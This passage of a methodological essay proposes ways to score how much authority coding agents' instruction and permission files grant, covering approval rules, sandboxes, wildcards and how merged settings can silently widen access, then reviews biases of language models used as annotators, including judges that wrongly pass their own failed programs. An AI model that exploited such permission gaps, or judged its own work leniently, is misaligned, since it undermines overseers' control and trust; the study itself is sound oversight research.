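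| 21 | Deny `Bash(git push origin main)` | Dropped: repeats 7 |
| | *Developer's permission file* | |
| 22 | Allow `Bash(git push *)` | Dropped: 16 takes priority |

### Splitting the files into provisions

In a permission file, each rule is a provision, but prose is harder to divide. Yan treated each line or sentence as one unit, so provisions 6 and 7 would count as one. Zarzycki had a model split the text by meaning, so each unit held one claim or instruction regardless of line breaks. An introductory phrase stayed with its list, while independent rules under the same heading became separate units. When Zarzycki checked 60 of these units by hand, 55 had the right boundaries and the other five were missing a part.

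Splitting by meaning suits the discretion score better, because two prohibitions limit the agent in two ways even if they share a sentence. It also provides a rule for mixed provisions: "You may update packages if all tests pass" counts as two provisions, a grant and a constraint. The number of constraints then can't exceed the number of provisions, so the frequency-based score can't fall below zero.

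The model should see the whole file while it codes each provision, because a bullet such as "Production data" is meaningless without its heading, "Never touch". The model should also copy the exact words it relied on, so a program can check that they appear in the file. In Zarzycki's data, that check succeeded for 99.4% of statements.

### Deciding whom each provision addresses

Statutes usually name whoever has a power or duty, but instruction files rarely do. Zarzycki found that nearly all directives address an unnamed agent. Only 8.6% of repositories name a particular agent anywhere, and 8.3% have a directive for human contributors.

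The sensible default is therefore to treat an instruction without a subject as addressed to the agent. Rules for other people or other agents count as information because they don't change the agent's authority. For example, "Reviewers must reply within two days" doesn't affect what the agent may do, and a line in AGENTS.md that forbids Codex to run database migrations doesn't limit Claude Code.

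The hard cases are flat statements such as "Maintainers merge pull requests". Grammatically, this example describes what other people do, but most readers would conclude that the agent shouldn't merge anything. Such statements were among the security rules that Yan's keyword search missed. The codebook needs an explicit rule for them, and a reasonable one is to label a statement as a constraint if it reserves for somebody else an action that the agent could otherwise take.

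### An adapted codebook

Each provision gets one of four labels. A grant lets the agent choose whether to do something, or lets it act without asking. A constraint limits how, when or whether the agent may use its authority. A duty requires the agent to do a task without giving it discretion or restricting another action. Any other provision is labeled information.

Separating information from the rest has a precedent in institutional grammar, a scheme that social scientists use to break rules into parts. It distinguishes regulative statements, which set out what actors should or may do, from constitutive ones, which describe the setting. *IG Parser* (2025) presents software for coding texts in this way and notes that the scheme covers informal agreements as well as laws. Provision 1 is constitutive. Provision 2 describes an action, but the actor is another piece of software.

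Duties need their own label because they are common and would distort either count if included in it. Epstein and O'Halloran did not treat an order to publish information as a grant, and an order to update a changelog gives an agent no more freedom than that.

The table below adapts Franchino's 12 types of constraint. It merges his four types of approval and override into two, drops public hearings, and adds three types at the bottom.

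| Type | Meaning for an agent |
|---|---|
| Time limit | The authority ends after a date, a session or a number of steps |
| Budget | The agent may use only so much money or computing power |
| Report | The agent must tell somebody what it did |
| Consultation | The agent must seek advice but may ignore it |
| Prior approval | The agent must wait for somebody to agree |
| Override | Somebody can stop or undo the action |
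| Procedure | The agent must take certain steps before it acts |
| Justification | The agent must record its reasons so that others can challenge them |
| Protected resource | Certain files, data or systems are off limits |
| Prohibited action | The agent may not do something at all |
| Confinement | The agent must work inside a sandbox or a limited network |
| No sub-delegation | The agent may not pass its authority to other agents or widen it |

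Some boundaries between types are hard to draw. "Never edit `migrations/`" names both an action and a folder. One test is whether the agent could do the same thing to a different file. It could, so this is a protected resource. "Don't push to the main branch" would also fit that type if the coder treats the branch as a resource. Merging the two types would leave three in use and raise the type-based score from 0.20 to 0.22 if the codebook then has 11 types, or to 0.23 if it still has 12.

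The boundary between a duty and a procedure matters more because it comes up often. In Zarzycki's sample, the most common specific subject of the rules was verification before the agent declares its work done, which appeared in 49.7% of repositories. "Run the tests before every commit" is a constraint under this codebook because it sets a condition on committing, while "Run the tests when you finish" is a duty because no other action depends on it. The wording differs only slightly, so a coding model will need both examples in its prompt.

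Lists of commands are also hard to classify. Zarzycki's labels agreed poorly with the models' on whether a statement was a rule, a description or a reference (kappa of 0.33 to 0.40), partly because Zarzycki read annotated lists of commands as rules. A line like "`pytest`: runs the tests" can at once describe a command, refer to it and tell the agent to use it. Here it counts as information unless the text calls for the agent to run the command.

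### Where statutory templates misfire

The templates that Vannoni and colleagues wrote for state laws depend on modal verbs, which instruction files mostly don't use. Zarzycki found that the plain imperative was the most common form of directive. The table applies the templates to four lines from the invented AGENTS.md and two other plausible lines.

| Line | Statutory template | Adapted codebook |
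|---|---|---|
| Run the tests before every commit. | No match | Constraint |
| Never edit `migrations/`. | No match | Constraint |
| You must ask before deleting files. | Delegation | Constraint |
| You may update packages without asking. | Permission | Grant |
| You don't have to ask before running tests. | Entitlement | Grant |
| You can find the database schema in `docs/`. | Permission | Information |

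"Run the tests before every commit" has neither a subject nor a modal verb, so no template can match it. Institutional grammar has the same problem. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a full rule in this grammar states who must act, whether the action is required or forbidden, what the action is, when it applies and what happens otherwise. A statement with only the actor, the action and the condition is a "strategy", not a rule. A coder who applied this definition literally to an instruction file would leave out most of its rules, so the coder has to supply the missing "you must" first.

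"You must ask before deleting files" is miscoded in the opposite way. It has a subject, a strict modal and an active verb, so it matches the template for delegation, although it only limits the agent. The same error would occur in a statute with "The Governor must ask the board", but it matters more here because approval requirements are among the main ways to limit an agent.

Over the whole AGENTS.md file, the templates find one delegation (provision 4), which is actually a constraint, and one permission (provision 8). They label none of the five constraints correctly. Vannoni and colleagues' formula leaves out permissions, so the prose alone scores 1/11, or 0.09. The correct labels are two grants and five constraints, which give 2/11 × (1 − 5/11), or 0.10. The two scores nearly match by accident, so a researcher who validated the tool by comparing final scores on this file would conclude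 that it worked.

### A parser for the rules and a model for the prose

An ordinary parser can read the permission files without a language model, because their rules have a fixed format and a documented effect. It produces the same result every time. The parser codes an allow rule as a grant and an ask rule as a requirement for prior approval. It codes a deny rule as a protected resource if the rule names a file, and as a prohibited action otherwise.

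A model could do this too, but it would introduce errors for no benefit. It might misjudge what an asterisk covers or overlook that a rule matches nothing. Yan's results suggest that models accept too many matches when they reason about such rules. When a language model judged whether one of Claude Code's controls could enforce a security rule written in prose, it found every true match, but only 35% of the matches it reported were real. For example, it would accept a permission rule that blocks `npm publish` as a match for "run npm publish only when cutting a release", although the permission rule applies whether or not a release is being cut. That task involved prose as well as permission rules, so a model would probably do better on permission rules alone.

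A parser can't always determine what the command in a rule does. It can establish that `./deploy.sh` requires approval, but not that the script puts the shop's new version online. If the score is to reflect how serious an action is, a person or a model has to read the script.

A model or a person has to code the prose, because the same limit can be worded in many ways. Yan's keyword search missed many security rules, although its word list was made for these files. Cost is no obstacle to using a model, since Zarzycki spent $195.68 to split and label 341,852 statements, or about $0.57 per thousand. The prompt should tell the model to treat the file as data, as Zarzycki's prompts did, because the file consists largely of instructions to a language model.

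*Aletheia* (2026), a method for testing whether coding agents' permissions are necessary, uses a language model to translate each prose rule into permission declarations, which software then checks. Each declaration names an operation and the resource it applies to. A researcher could then compare prose directly with a permission file, but the unit of counting would change. In the paper's running example, what a developer would call one permission becomes three, with separate declarations for reading an archive, running a copy program and connecting to another computer.

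### Resolving conflicts between files

Provisions 16 and 22 conflict on `git push`. Claude Code merges the lists and checks ask rules before allow rules, so the agent has to ask, and the developer's allow rule, provision 22, has no effect. The coder therefore drops it. Merging can also leave an agent with more authority than the project's file suggests. *Stop asking me* (2026), a blog post on these settings, points out that a narrow allow list for one project doesn't remove a broad permission in the user's own file.

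The parser has to follow the order of priority for each setting in each product. Claude Code's sandbox has its own lists of readable and unreadable files. According to the University of Vermont's staff guide, permission to read takes priority over a ban in those lists, so users can widen their access. In Claude Code's permission rules, a ban takes priority, and users can't undo one that the organization has set. In OpenCode, another coding agent, the last matching rule applies (*Harness Engineering*, 2026), so swapping two lines can change the outcome.

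Provision 21 blocks one way of pushing to the main branch, but provision 7 already forbids pushing there in general. Counting both would make the configuration look more constrained just because the team wrote the same limit twice. If one provision entirely covers another of the same kind, the coder should keep only the broader one. For some purposes the narrower one is still worth noting, because the software enforces provision 21, while provision 7 depends on the model following it.

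When prose instructions and a permission file disagree, this codebook applies the stricter one. The resulting score measures the freedom the owner meant to leave the agent, assuming the agent follows its instructions. A researcher who wants to know only what the software permits should score the permission files alone.

Conflicts within the prose are harder to settle because Claude Code joins its instruction files. The coding model can flag contradictions, but a person should check the flags, since many of those that dos Santos and colleagues reviewed were false alarms.

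The coder also has to check which files the agent reads. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code by default ignores AGENTS.md if the folder contains a private file called CLAUDE.local.md. If the shop's developer adds one containing only the line "Use British spelling", all 11 provisions in AGENTS.md drop out without warning. Provision 21 counts again, because the broader ban that made it redundant is gone. The configuration now has 11 provisions, including four grants and six constraints of three types, and both versions of its score go up.

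### Computing the score

After these steps, the configuration has 20 provisions, including 6 grants and 10 constraints of 4 types. The delegation ratio is 6/20, or 0.30. With the type-based constraint ratio, the discretion score is

0.30 × (1 − 4/12) = 0.20.

With the frequency-based ratio it is

0.30 × (1 − 10/20) = 0.15.

Vannoni and colleagues used the frequency-based version because they saw no practical way to list every possible type of constraint across 50 states and a hundred years. The same argument applies to agents, because there is no agreed list of constraint types for them, and the 12 types above could as easily have been 10 or 15.

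The next table shows how the scores respond to coding errors and to changes in the files.

| Case | Provisions | Grants | Constraints | Types | Type-based score | Frequency-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As coded | 20 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.150 |
| Provisions 21 and 22 kept | 22 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0.212 | 0.159 |
| Provision 2 misread as a reporting requirement | 20 | 6 | 11 | 5 | 0.175 | 0.135 |
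| Provision 3 labeled as a duty | 20 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 0.225 | 0.165 |
| Provision 4 labeled as a grant | 20 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 0.233 | 0.193 |
| Information left out of the count | 18 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.222 | 0.148 |
| Ten lines of background added | 30 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| CLAUDE.local.md added | 11 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0.273 | 0.165 |
| All grants replaced with `Bash(*)` | 15 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.044 | 0.022 |

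Provision 2 is easy to mislabel because it contains the word "reports" and a recipient. If the model labels it as a reporting requirement, the coding gains a fifth type that the configuration doesn't contain. The type-based score then falls by an eighth and the frequency-based score by a tenth. If the model instead mislabels it as a type that is already present, the type-based score stays at 0.20.

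A single wrong label matters this much because configurations are short. In a law with hundreds of provisions, one wrong label would hardly change the frequency-based score. The median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census has 818 words, so many real configurations will be nearly as sensitive as this one.

Background text dilutes the score even when it is labeled correctly. Ten more lines about the shop's history would cut the type-based version by a third. Leaving information out of the count solves this. Vannoni and colleagues tried something similar when they divided by the number of provisions about the governor instead of all provisions, and their main result held. For agents, this choice will often affect the score more than it does here. Only about half of the statements in Zarzycki's average repository are rules, so dropping the rest would nearly double the delegation ratio. But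 the coder then has to separate rules from command lists reliably, which is where the models' labels differed from Zarzycki's.

### What silence means

A government agency has only the powers that the law gives it, and the discretion formula depends on this assumption. If a statute doesn't mention fines, the agency generally can't impose any, so a law that grants no powers rightly scores zero.

The law treats human agents similarly. Kolt explains that they must stay within the authority their principal granted. But instructions are never complete, so agents have to interpret them, and constantly asking for clarification defeats the purpose of delegating. Kolt expects AI agents to face the same difficulty.

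When the provisions don't mention an action, the agent's software determines whether it can act without asking. For example, none of the 20 provisions mentions starting a database or sending an email. In manual mode, Claude Code would ask the user before running a command that did either, while in bypass mode it would run the command without asking. OpenCode, according to *Harness Engineering*, allows everything inside the project by default. The discretion score is 0.20 in all three cases because the provisions are the same.

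An agent with no configuration has no score, because its delegation ratio would be 0/0. An agent whose configuration contains a single line of information scores zero, the same as a law that leaves nothing to the agency. It gets this score even in bypass mode, where it would have about as much freedom as the software can give it.

Counting the permission mode as a provision would raise the type-based score by far too little when bypass mode is switched on. Bypass mode would add a seventh grant, and the score would rise only from 0.20 to 7/21 × (1 − 4/12), or 0.22.

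### The wildcard problem

Suppose the developer, tired of approval prompts, replaces all six grants with a single allow rule, `Bash(*)`. The agent can now run any shell command without asking unless another provision limits it. It can install software, change the test code and query the database. The type-based score drops from 0.20 to 0.04, and the frequency-based score from 0.15 to 0.02.

The formula fails because it gives every grant the same weight. This was already a weakness for statutes, but legislators seldom write a provision that lets an agency do anything, while developers can write one in seven characters. If the developer had kept the six narrow grants and added the wildcard, the score would have risen only to 0.22. The same new authority can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on whether the developer removes the narrow grants.

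*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* includes a real, complete permission file with 5 allow rules, all wildcards, and 11 deny rules, which fall under two of the types above, prohibited actions and protected resources. Counting only the rules, the file scores 0.26 with the type-based ratio, 5/16 × (1 − 2/12), and 0.10 with the frequency-based one. The file also enables a mode that accepts edits and a setting that automatically allows sandboxed shell commands. If its owner deleted all 5 allow rules, both scores would fall to zero, but the agent could still edit project files and run sandboxed commands without asking.

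Counting those settings as provisions avoids a score of zero. The mode and the automatic approval become grants, and the sandbox becomes a constraint of a third type. The type-based score is then 0.28 with the five allow rules and 0.11 without them. Removing the rules still cuts the score by more than half, although the agent loses little of its freedom.

### Weighting grants by the actions they cover

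The obvious remedy is to count actions instead of provisions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines an agent's "delegation envelope" as the set of actions it may take on its own under the rules in force. At the edge of the envelope the agent has to ask, and outside it the agent must refer the matter to someone else or not act. A researcher can estimate the size of the envelope by drawing up a fixed list of actions and working out how the configuration handles each one.

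The table does this for 25 actions that a coding agent might attempt on the shop's computer. It applies whichever is stricter, the prose or the permission rules, and assumes manual mode.

| Actions | Six narrow grants | One wildcard |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests, format code, commit a change, edit a file in `src/` | Allowed | Allowed |
| Install a package, refactor a test, create a branch, start a container, stop a process, query the database, download a file with a Python script, send an email from a script, rename a folder, change a file's access rights, install system software, schedule a recurring job | Ask | Allowed |
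| Delete a file, push a feature branch, deploy the shop, change payment code | Ask | Ask |
| Push to the main branch, edit a migration, run `curl`, use `WebFetch`, read `.env` | Blocked | Blocked |

The agent can take 4 of the 25 actions (16%) on its own with the narrow grants, and 16 (64%) with the wildcard. The measure now moves in the right direction, and it also accounts for actions the rules don't mention. If the developer keeps the original files but switches to bypass mode, the 12 actions in the second row become available, and the share rises to at least 64% even though no rule has changed.

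The exercise also shows that one grant doesn't work. Provision 8 lets the agent update packages without asking, but no allow rule covers the command, so the software prompts for approval anyway. The discretion score still counts the grant in full.

Actions that need approval could receive partial credit, since the user will often agree. If each counts as half, the narrow version scores 48% and the wildcard version 72%. Half is arbitrary, but treating procedural limits as weaker than substantive ones has a precedent. Vannoni and colleagues quote the political scientists John Huber and Charles Shipan, who argue that an agency can write a report or consult a group and still do what it wants. Approval is stricter than those requirements because the user can refuse.

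Putting this share into the old formula in place of the delegation ratio would count the constraints twice. They have already reduced the share by blocking actions or requiring approval, and the formula's discount would reduce it again.

The main weakness is that the result depends on the researcher's list of what an agent might do. If the list contained a hundred more shell commands that no rule mentions, the wildcard version would score nearly 100%. A company could reduce this problem by taking the list from its own logs of what its agents attempted over the past month. It would have to keep the list fixed to make scores comparable over time, and the logs would underrepresent actions that existing rules discourage.

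The actions also differ in importance, yet renaming a folder counts as much as querying a customer database. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for assessing the risk of AI agents, sorts an agent's tools into severity classes and weights them accordingly. It also requires the business to assign a separate impact score from 1 to 10, with 10 for an agent that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. Weights like these would make the measure more useful for assessing risk, but freedom and risk are different. An agent that may rearrange all of a company's documents has a lot of discretion even if none of its choices matter much.

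A cruder method avoids the list. Cihon and colleagues put a system in their highest class for actions if it can execute code in a way that permits arbitrary actions, whatever else its settings contain, so a wildcard can't lower the rating. But 8 of their 10 applications were in the top class, so the rating hardly distinguishes between them. The raters also agreed least on this attribute (a kappa of 0.30, compared with 0.64 overall). The method may still be enough for a researcher who wants to know which configurations are practically unrestricted.

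### Ranking whole configurations

The other remedy is to stop counting and have people or a model compare two configurations at a time, as researchers have done with laws and ordinances. Anyone who knows what `Bash(*)` means would say that the wildcard version gives the agent more freedom. This pair would make a good test of a coding model because the right answer is clear and the freer configuration is shorter, so a model that just picks the longer text would get it wrong.

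The number of model calls is manageable. If a company has 300 configurations and each is compared 40 times, as the ordinances in LOCUS were on average, there are 6,000 pairs to judge. Judging each pair in both orders takes 12,000 calls.

Wildcards cause a statistical problem here too. If the configurations with a wildcard win every comparison against those without one, the Bradley–Terry model has no best estimate of the gap between the two groups, because a larger gap always fits the results slightly better. Software will either fail or report a huge number that depends on when it stopped. Methods such as TrueSkill avoid this by assuming in advance how far apart scores are likely to be, but that assumption then largely determines the gap, so only the order of the two groups is meaningful.

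A model given only the raw files would also have to work out which rules override others and what happens when no rule matches. It makes more sense for the parser to do that first and give the model the prose and a summary of what each configuration allows, blocks and requires approval for. The comparison should also include a few fixed reference points, such as an agent that can only read files and one in bypass mode with no other rules, so that a score would show where a configuration lies between two known cases.

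For most purposes, the share of actions seems the better choice. A reader can trace it back to particular rules, and it has a true zero. Paired comparison is more useful for configurations written mainly in prose, where much of the agent's freedom depends on phrases like "use your judgment" that no list of actions captures well.

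## How the coding model's own biases enter the scores

The language model that codes the prose will make mistakes, and they matter most when a researcher compares groups of files, such as two vendors' agent files or files from before and after a policy change. If mistakes are equally common in both groups, a real difference looks smaller than it is. If they are more common in one group, the researcher may find a difference that doesn't exist.

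### Errors that create a gap

Suppose a researcher codes instruction files for agents from two vendors, A and B. In both sets, 20% of provisions are grants, and the coding model finds 90% of them. But B's files contain more lines like "You can find the schema in `docs/`", which resemble grants. The model therefore wrongly flags 20% of the other provisions in B's files, compared with 10% in A's. The measured share of grants is

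measured share = recall × true share + false alarm rate × (1 − true share).

For A, this gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. For B, it gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 34%. The researcher would conclude that B's users grant their agents more authority, even though the true shares are the same.

More data would only make the false result look more certain. With 1,000 provisions per vendor, the eight-point gap is already almost four standard errors if the provisions are independent. The usual accuracy check would not reveal the problem either, because the model's F1 over both sets together is 0.72, well above the 0.5 that Franchino and colleagues accept.

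If the false alarm rate is instead 10% for both vendors, but 30% of B's provisions are grants, B's measured share is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7, which is again 34%. The same two measured shares can therefore come from a real gap of ten points or from no gap, and the model's labels alone are not enough to tell which. When recall and the false alarm rate are the same in both groups, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by the difference between the two rates, here 0.8. Such errors shrink the measured gap, but apart from chance they can't create or reverse a gap as long as recall is higher than the false alarm rate.

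*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random error, which has no pattern, from systematic error, which departs from the intended concept in a consistent way. Systematic error does little harm to a comparison between groups if it affects every file equally, but it can distort the comparison if it depends on something that differs between the groups, such as writing style.

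Error of this kind can also hide a real gap. American researchers often guess voters' race from their surnames and where they live, and this method too often classifies minority voters in wealthy, educated neighborhoods as White. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) compared such guesses with voters' true race and found that the guesses understated racial gaps in turnout and neighborhood income. For these two outcomes, the gaps estimated from language models' labels were closest to the true ones, so a language model can have less of this bias than the tool it replaces.

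For agent files, the clearest evidence of bias is that coding models apply some labels too often, as GPT-5 did with the agent's role and Yan's model did with built-in controls. Both results are averages over many files, so they don't show whether this over-labeling affects one vendor's files more than another's. The evidence on prompt wording, position, self-preference and safety training comes from other kinds of text, so applying it to agent files is an inference.

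### How often the errors change a conclusion

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a researcher would reach the wrong conclusion by using a model's labels in place of human ones. They had 18 models, with several prompts each, perform 37 labeling tasks from published social science studies, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels, either on whether there was a statistically significant difference or on the direction of that difference.

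The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. Each figure averages two error rates. GPT-4o's labels showed a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%.

The 26% is the more worrying figure. Completely random labels produced a false difference only 8% of the time, because random errors rarely line up with the groups. Part of the gap between the two rates probably comes from small real differences that narrowly missed significance with the human labels. But Baumann and colleagues also built labels with random errors and the same F1 as the models. On several tasks, the models' labels led to more wrong conclusions than these, as one would expect if the models' errors differ between groups.

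High accuracy only partly protected against wrong conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to them 16% of the time. Results near the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable.

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it. A dishonest researcher could easily produce a false finding, because for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. With only the seven best models, the share was still 70%. An honest researcher who tries a few prompts and keeps the one with the most sensible results also risks a false finding, though to a lesser degree.

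This study tested the same type of hypothesis as a comparison of two vendors' files, but its 31% rate may not apply to that comparison. The rate ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some models on tasks such as political ideology. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable ones did better, although the gains were slowing. In the Llama family, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters cut the rate only from 37% to 32%. More than a third of the tasks had just one reference label per text, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels.

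### Prompt wording and label order

Some American judges have asked chatbots what a word in a contract or a sentencing rule ordinarily means, which has led researchers to test how much the answer depends on how the question is worded. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 short scenarios about insurance claims and asked whether the policy covered the loss. They worded each question in nine ways without changing its substance. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario produced the same answer under all nine wordings.

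The table shows how often five of the wordings went against the answer that the same model gave under most of the nine.

| Form of the question | Disagreed with the model's majority answer |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | 9% |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | 13% |
| Option A: John is not covered. Option B: John is covered. | 24% |
| Option A: John is covered. Option B: John is not covered. | 39% |
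| Do you disagree that John is covered, yes or no? | 61% |

Models seem to respond partly to the form of a question. Some tend to agree with whatever statement they receive, some favor a particular option, and many handle negation badly. Three of the 15 models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when the question used the plain yes-or-no wording.

The headline result overstates the problem for a coding project. Several of the models tested had no training to follow instructions, and one was GPT-2, from 2019. One of the wordings contains a double negative that would confuse people too. GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 of the 138 scenarios. Current models are probably more consistent. But Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, searched for prompts that would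 bias chatbots and found that extremely subtle changes could lead to opposite readings. An average over ordinary wordings may therefore understate how much a motivated researcher could bias the answers.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports newer evidence from 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For most of them, small prompt changes altered labels significantly more often on texts that human coders disagreed on. Telling the model to play a role, such as an expert annotator, mattered little compared with giving it explicit classification rules.

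In agent files, rewording the coding prompt is most likely to change the scores of vague provisions like "Use your judgment with dependencies". If one vendor's files contain more of these provisions, a change of prompt will shift that vendor's scores more than the other's. The codebook question should be plain and positive ("Does this provision let the agent act without asking?"), and the researcher should settle on the wording before looking at any results by vendor. A company that tracks its scores over time has to rescore its old files whenever it edits the prompt.

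Bias from the order of the labels is easier to deal with. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a scheme that rotates a list of scores so that each appears equally often in each position, which takes twice as many orderings as there are options. The four labels grant, constraint, duty and information would therefore need eight runs per provision. A researcher could try this on a few hundred provisions to see whether order matters before paying to run all eight orderings on the whole collection.

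### Which model, and which version

Two models with the same codebook can read the same sentence differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, using rules written for AI systems, which are closer to agent files than insurance policies are. They rephrased 56 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude as rules such as "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models then judged whether chatbot replies from real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, the figure was over 85%.

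If each of the five models independently departed from a shared answer only 13% of the time, at least one would do so in about half of all cases (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Still, the differences were not just noise. He and colleagues also told the models to read the rules either narrowly or broadly, and checked which reading the models' answers resembled when they had neither instruction. All five leaned toward the broad reading, but to different degrees and not for every rule.

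The same tendency could affect labels in agent files. A broad reader might code "Be careful with the production database" as a constraint because it mentions a protected resource, while a narrow reader might see general advice and code it as information. Adding an interpretive instruction usually reduced disagreement on the five most contested rules. A codebook for agent files could likewise count a line as a constraint only if a reader could tell when the agent had broken it.

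General rankings are a poor guide to which model to use. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) scored 21 models against reference labels on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and 20th on another, which tests whether answers are correct. Part of that shift is meaningless, since adjacent models on the first benchmark were usually separated by less than a point. But the spread on the second was large, so a researcher who had picked Llama for its rank on the first would have been badly misled.

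A newer version of a model isn't necessarily less biased. Norman and colleagues measured how often each model's choice between two texts depended on their order, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 0.5 (always picking the same position). Among OpenAI's main models, this bias grew from 0.045 for GPT-4o to 0.053 for GPT-4.1 and 0.083 for GPT-5.4. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini scored only 0.013. If a company codes its files with one version in January and another in June, part of the apparent change in its agents' authority may come from the change of model. The company can check this by running the new version on January's files.

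Running the same model twice is a much weaker test of bias. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) showed that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 sometimes changed their answers to identical questions about who should win a case, even on the most deterministic setting. Repeated runs expose this instability, and averaging them reduces it, but they can't reveal a bias that is the same in every run. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were almost perfectly repeatable but had the strongest position bias of all 21 models.

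### Position in paired comparisons

When a model compares two configurations, the simplest bias is a tendency to favor the first or second position. Norman and colleagues' scores for this bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A score of 0.192 means that one position won 69% of the comparisons, even though every text appeared in both positions.

Suppose a script always puts last month's configuration first and this month's second. A model that picks the second of two equivalent configurations 69% of the time would rate this month's as freer at that rate even if nothing had changed, and the position bias would look like a trend. Judging every pair in both orders, as Peskoff and colleagues did for LOCUS, removes this error. But it also records a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order, so the scores no longer show which configuration the model would have picked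 without the bias.

A low bias score on one kind of text doesn't guarantee a low score on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 on the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used. But *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on pairs of news summaries, showing each pair in both orders, and found that its two verdicts didn't match for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first both times in only one.

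The direction of a model's position bias can change with the task. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had several small models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand and which of two student essays was better. GPT-5.4-nano, the model used for the LOCUS scores, kept its verdict in 78% of the school pairs and 79% of the essay pairs when the order changed. Among the pairs where its verdict changed, it favored whichever text came first in 61% of the school pairs but only 21% of the essay pairs.

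Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about these reversals, because most occur between nearly equal texts, where a wrong choice hardly affects the final ranking. In their most striking case, Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of the school pairs, but its ranking still correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, about the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69.

The order in which the model sees two configurations should matter less when a company wants to find its freest agents. A configuration with `Bash(*)` grants far more authority than one with six narrow grants, so a decent model should choose correctly in either order. Order is a greater concern when the company wants to know whether last month's edits widened an agent's authority, because two versions of one file often grant nearly the same amount.

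Text length is a smaller concern than it used to be. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between a text's extra length and the model's verdict (under 0.011 for all 21 models), although they tested only one set of judging instructions.

### Text from the model's own family

Coding agents draft many of their own instruction files, so a coding model may have to label text written by a model from its own family. If it labels that text differently than other text, its errors will almost certainly differ between vendors.

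Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether models favor answers from their own family, using four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). One model from each family judged pairs of answers from all four, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in total. No model judged its own answers; those from its family came from a different model. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the related judge than from the other three.

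Familiarity seems to explain much of the family effect. The judges predicted text from their own model family more easily, giving each token about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' text. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%, though they don't treat that as proof that familiarity causes the effect.

Yes-or-no verdicts, which resemble codebook labels more closely, show a similar bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 models whether answers met specific criteria. Some criteria were fully objective, such as whether a program passes a given test. Eight of the 12 models were significantly more likely to wrongly pass a failed program if they had written it than if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely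 to do so, although its overall accuracy was 97%. The effect was less consistent elsewhere. On criteria for medical chats, four models were significantly less generous to their own answers than to others'. A majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

Other tests on recent models give conflicting results. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong self-preference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the influence of writing style by having ten models rate lists of story elements that they or other models had picked from a common pool. The self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for list quality and each judge's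 strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

All of these tests measure whether a model rates text too highly. Coding a provision as a grant doesn't rate its quality, so it's unclear whether a model's preference for text from its own family would affect the label, or in which direction. A more plausible risk is that a model interprets phrasing typical of its own family more accurately and so makes fewer coding errors on it, which would also distort a comparison between vendors.

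Product names can also bias the scores, separately from style. Chae and colleagues found that describing a list as the judge's "own selection" rather than that of "another language model" raised its average score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had made it. Instruction files often contain such clues, such as the filename CLAUDE.md. Replacing product names with "the agent" before coding is easy, but it probably won't remove a bias that comes from style. In the medical test, though, telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced their self-preference.

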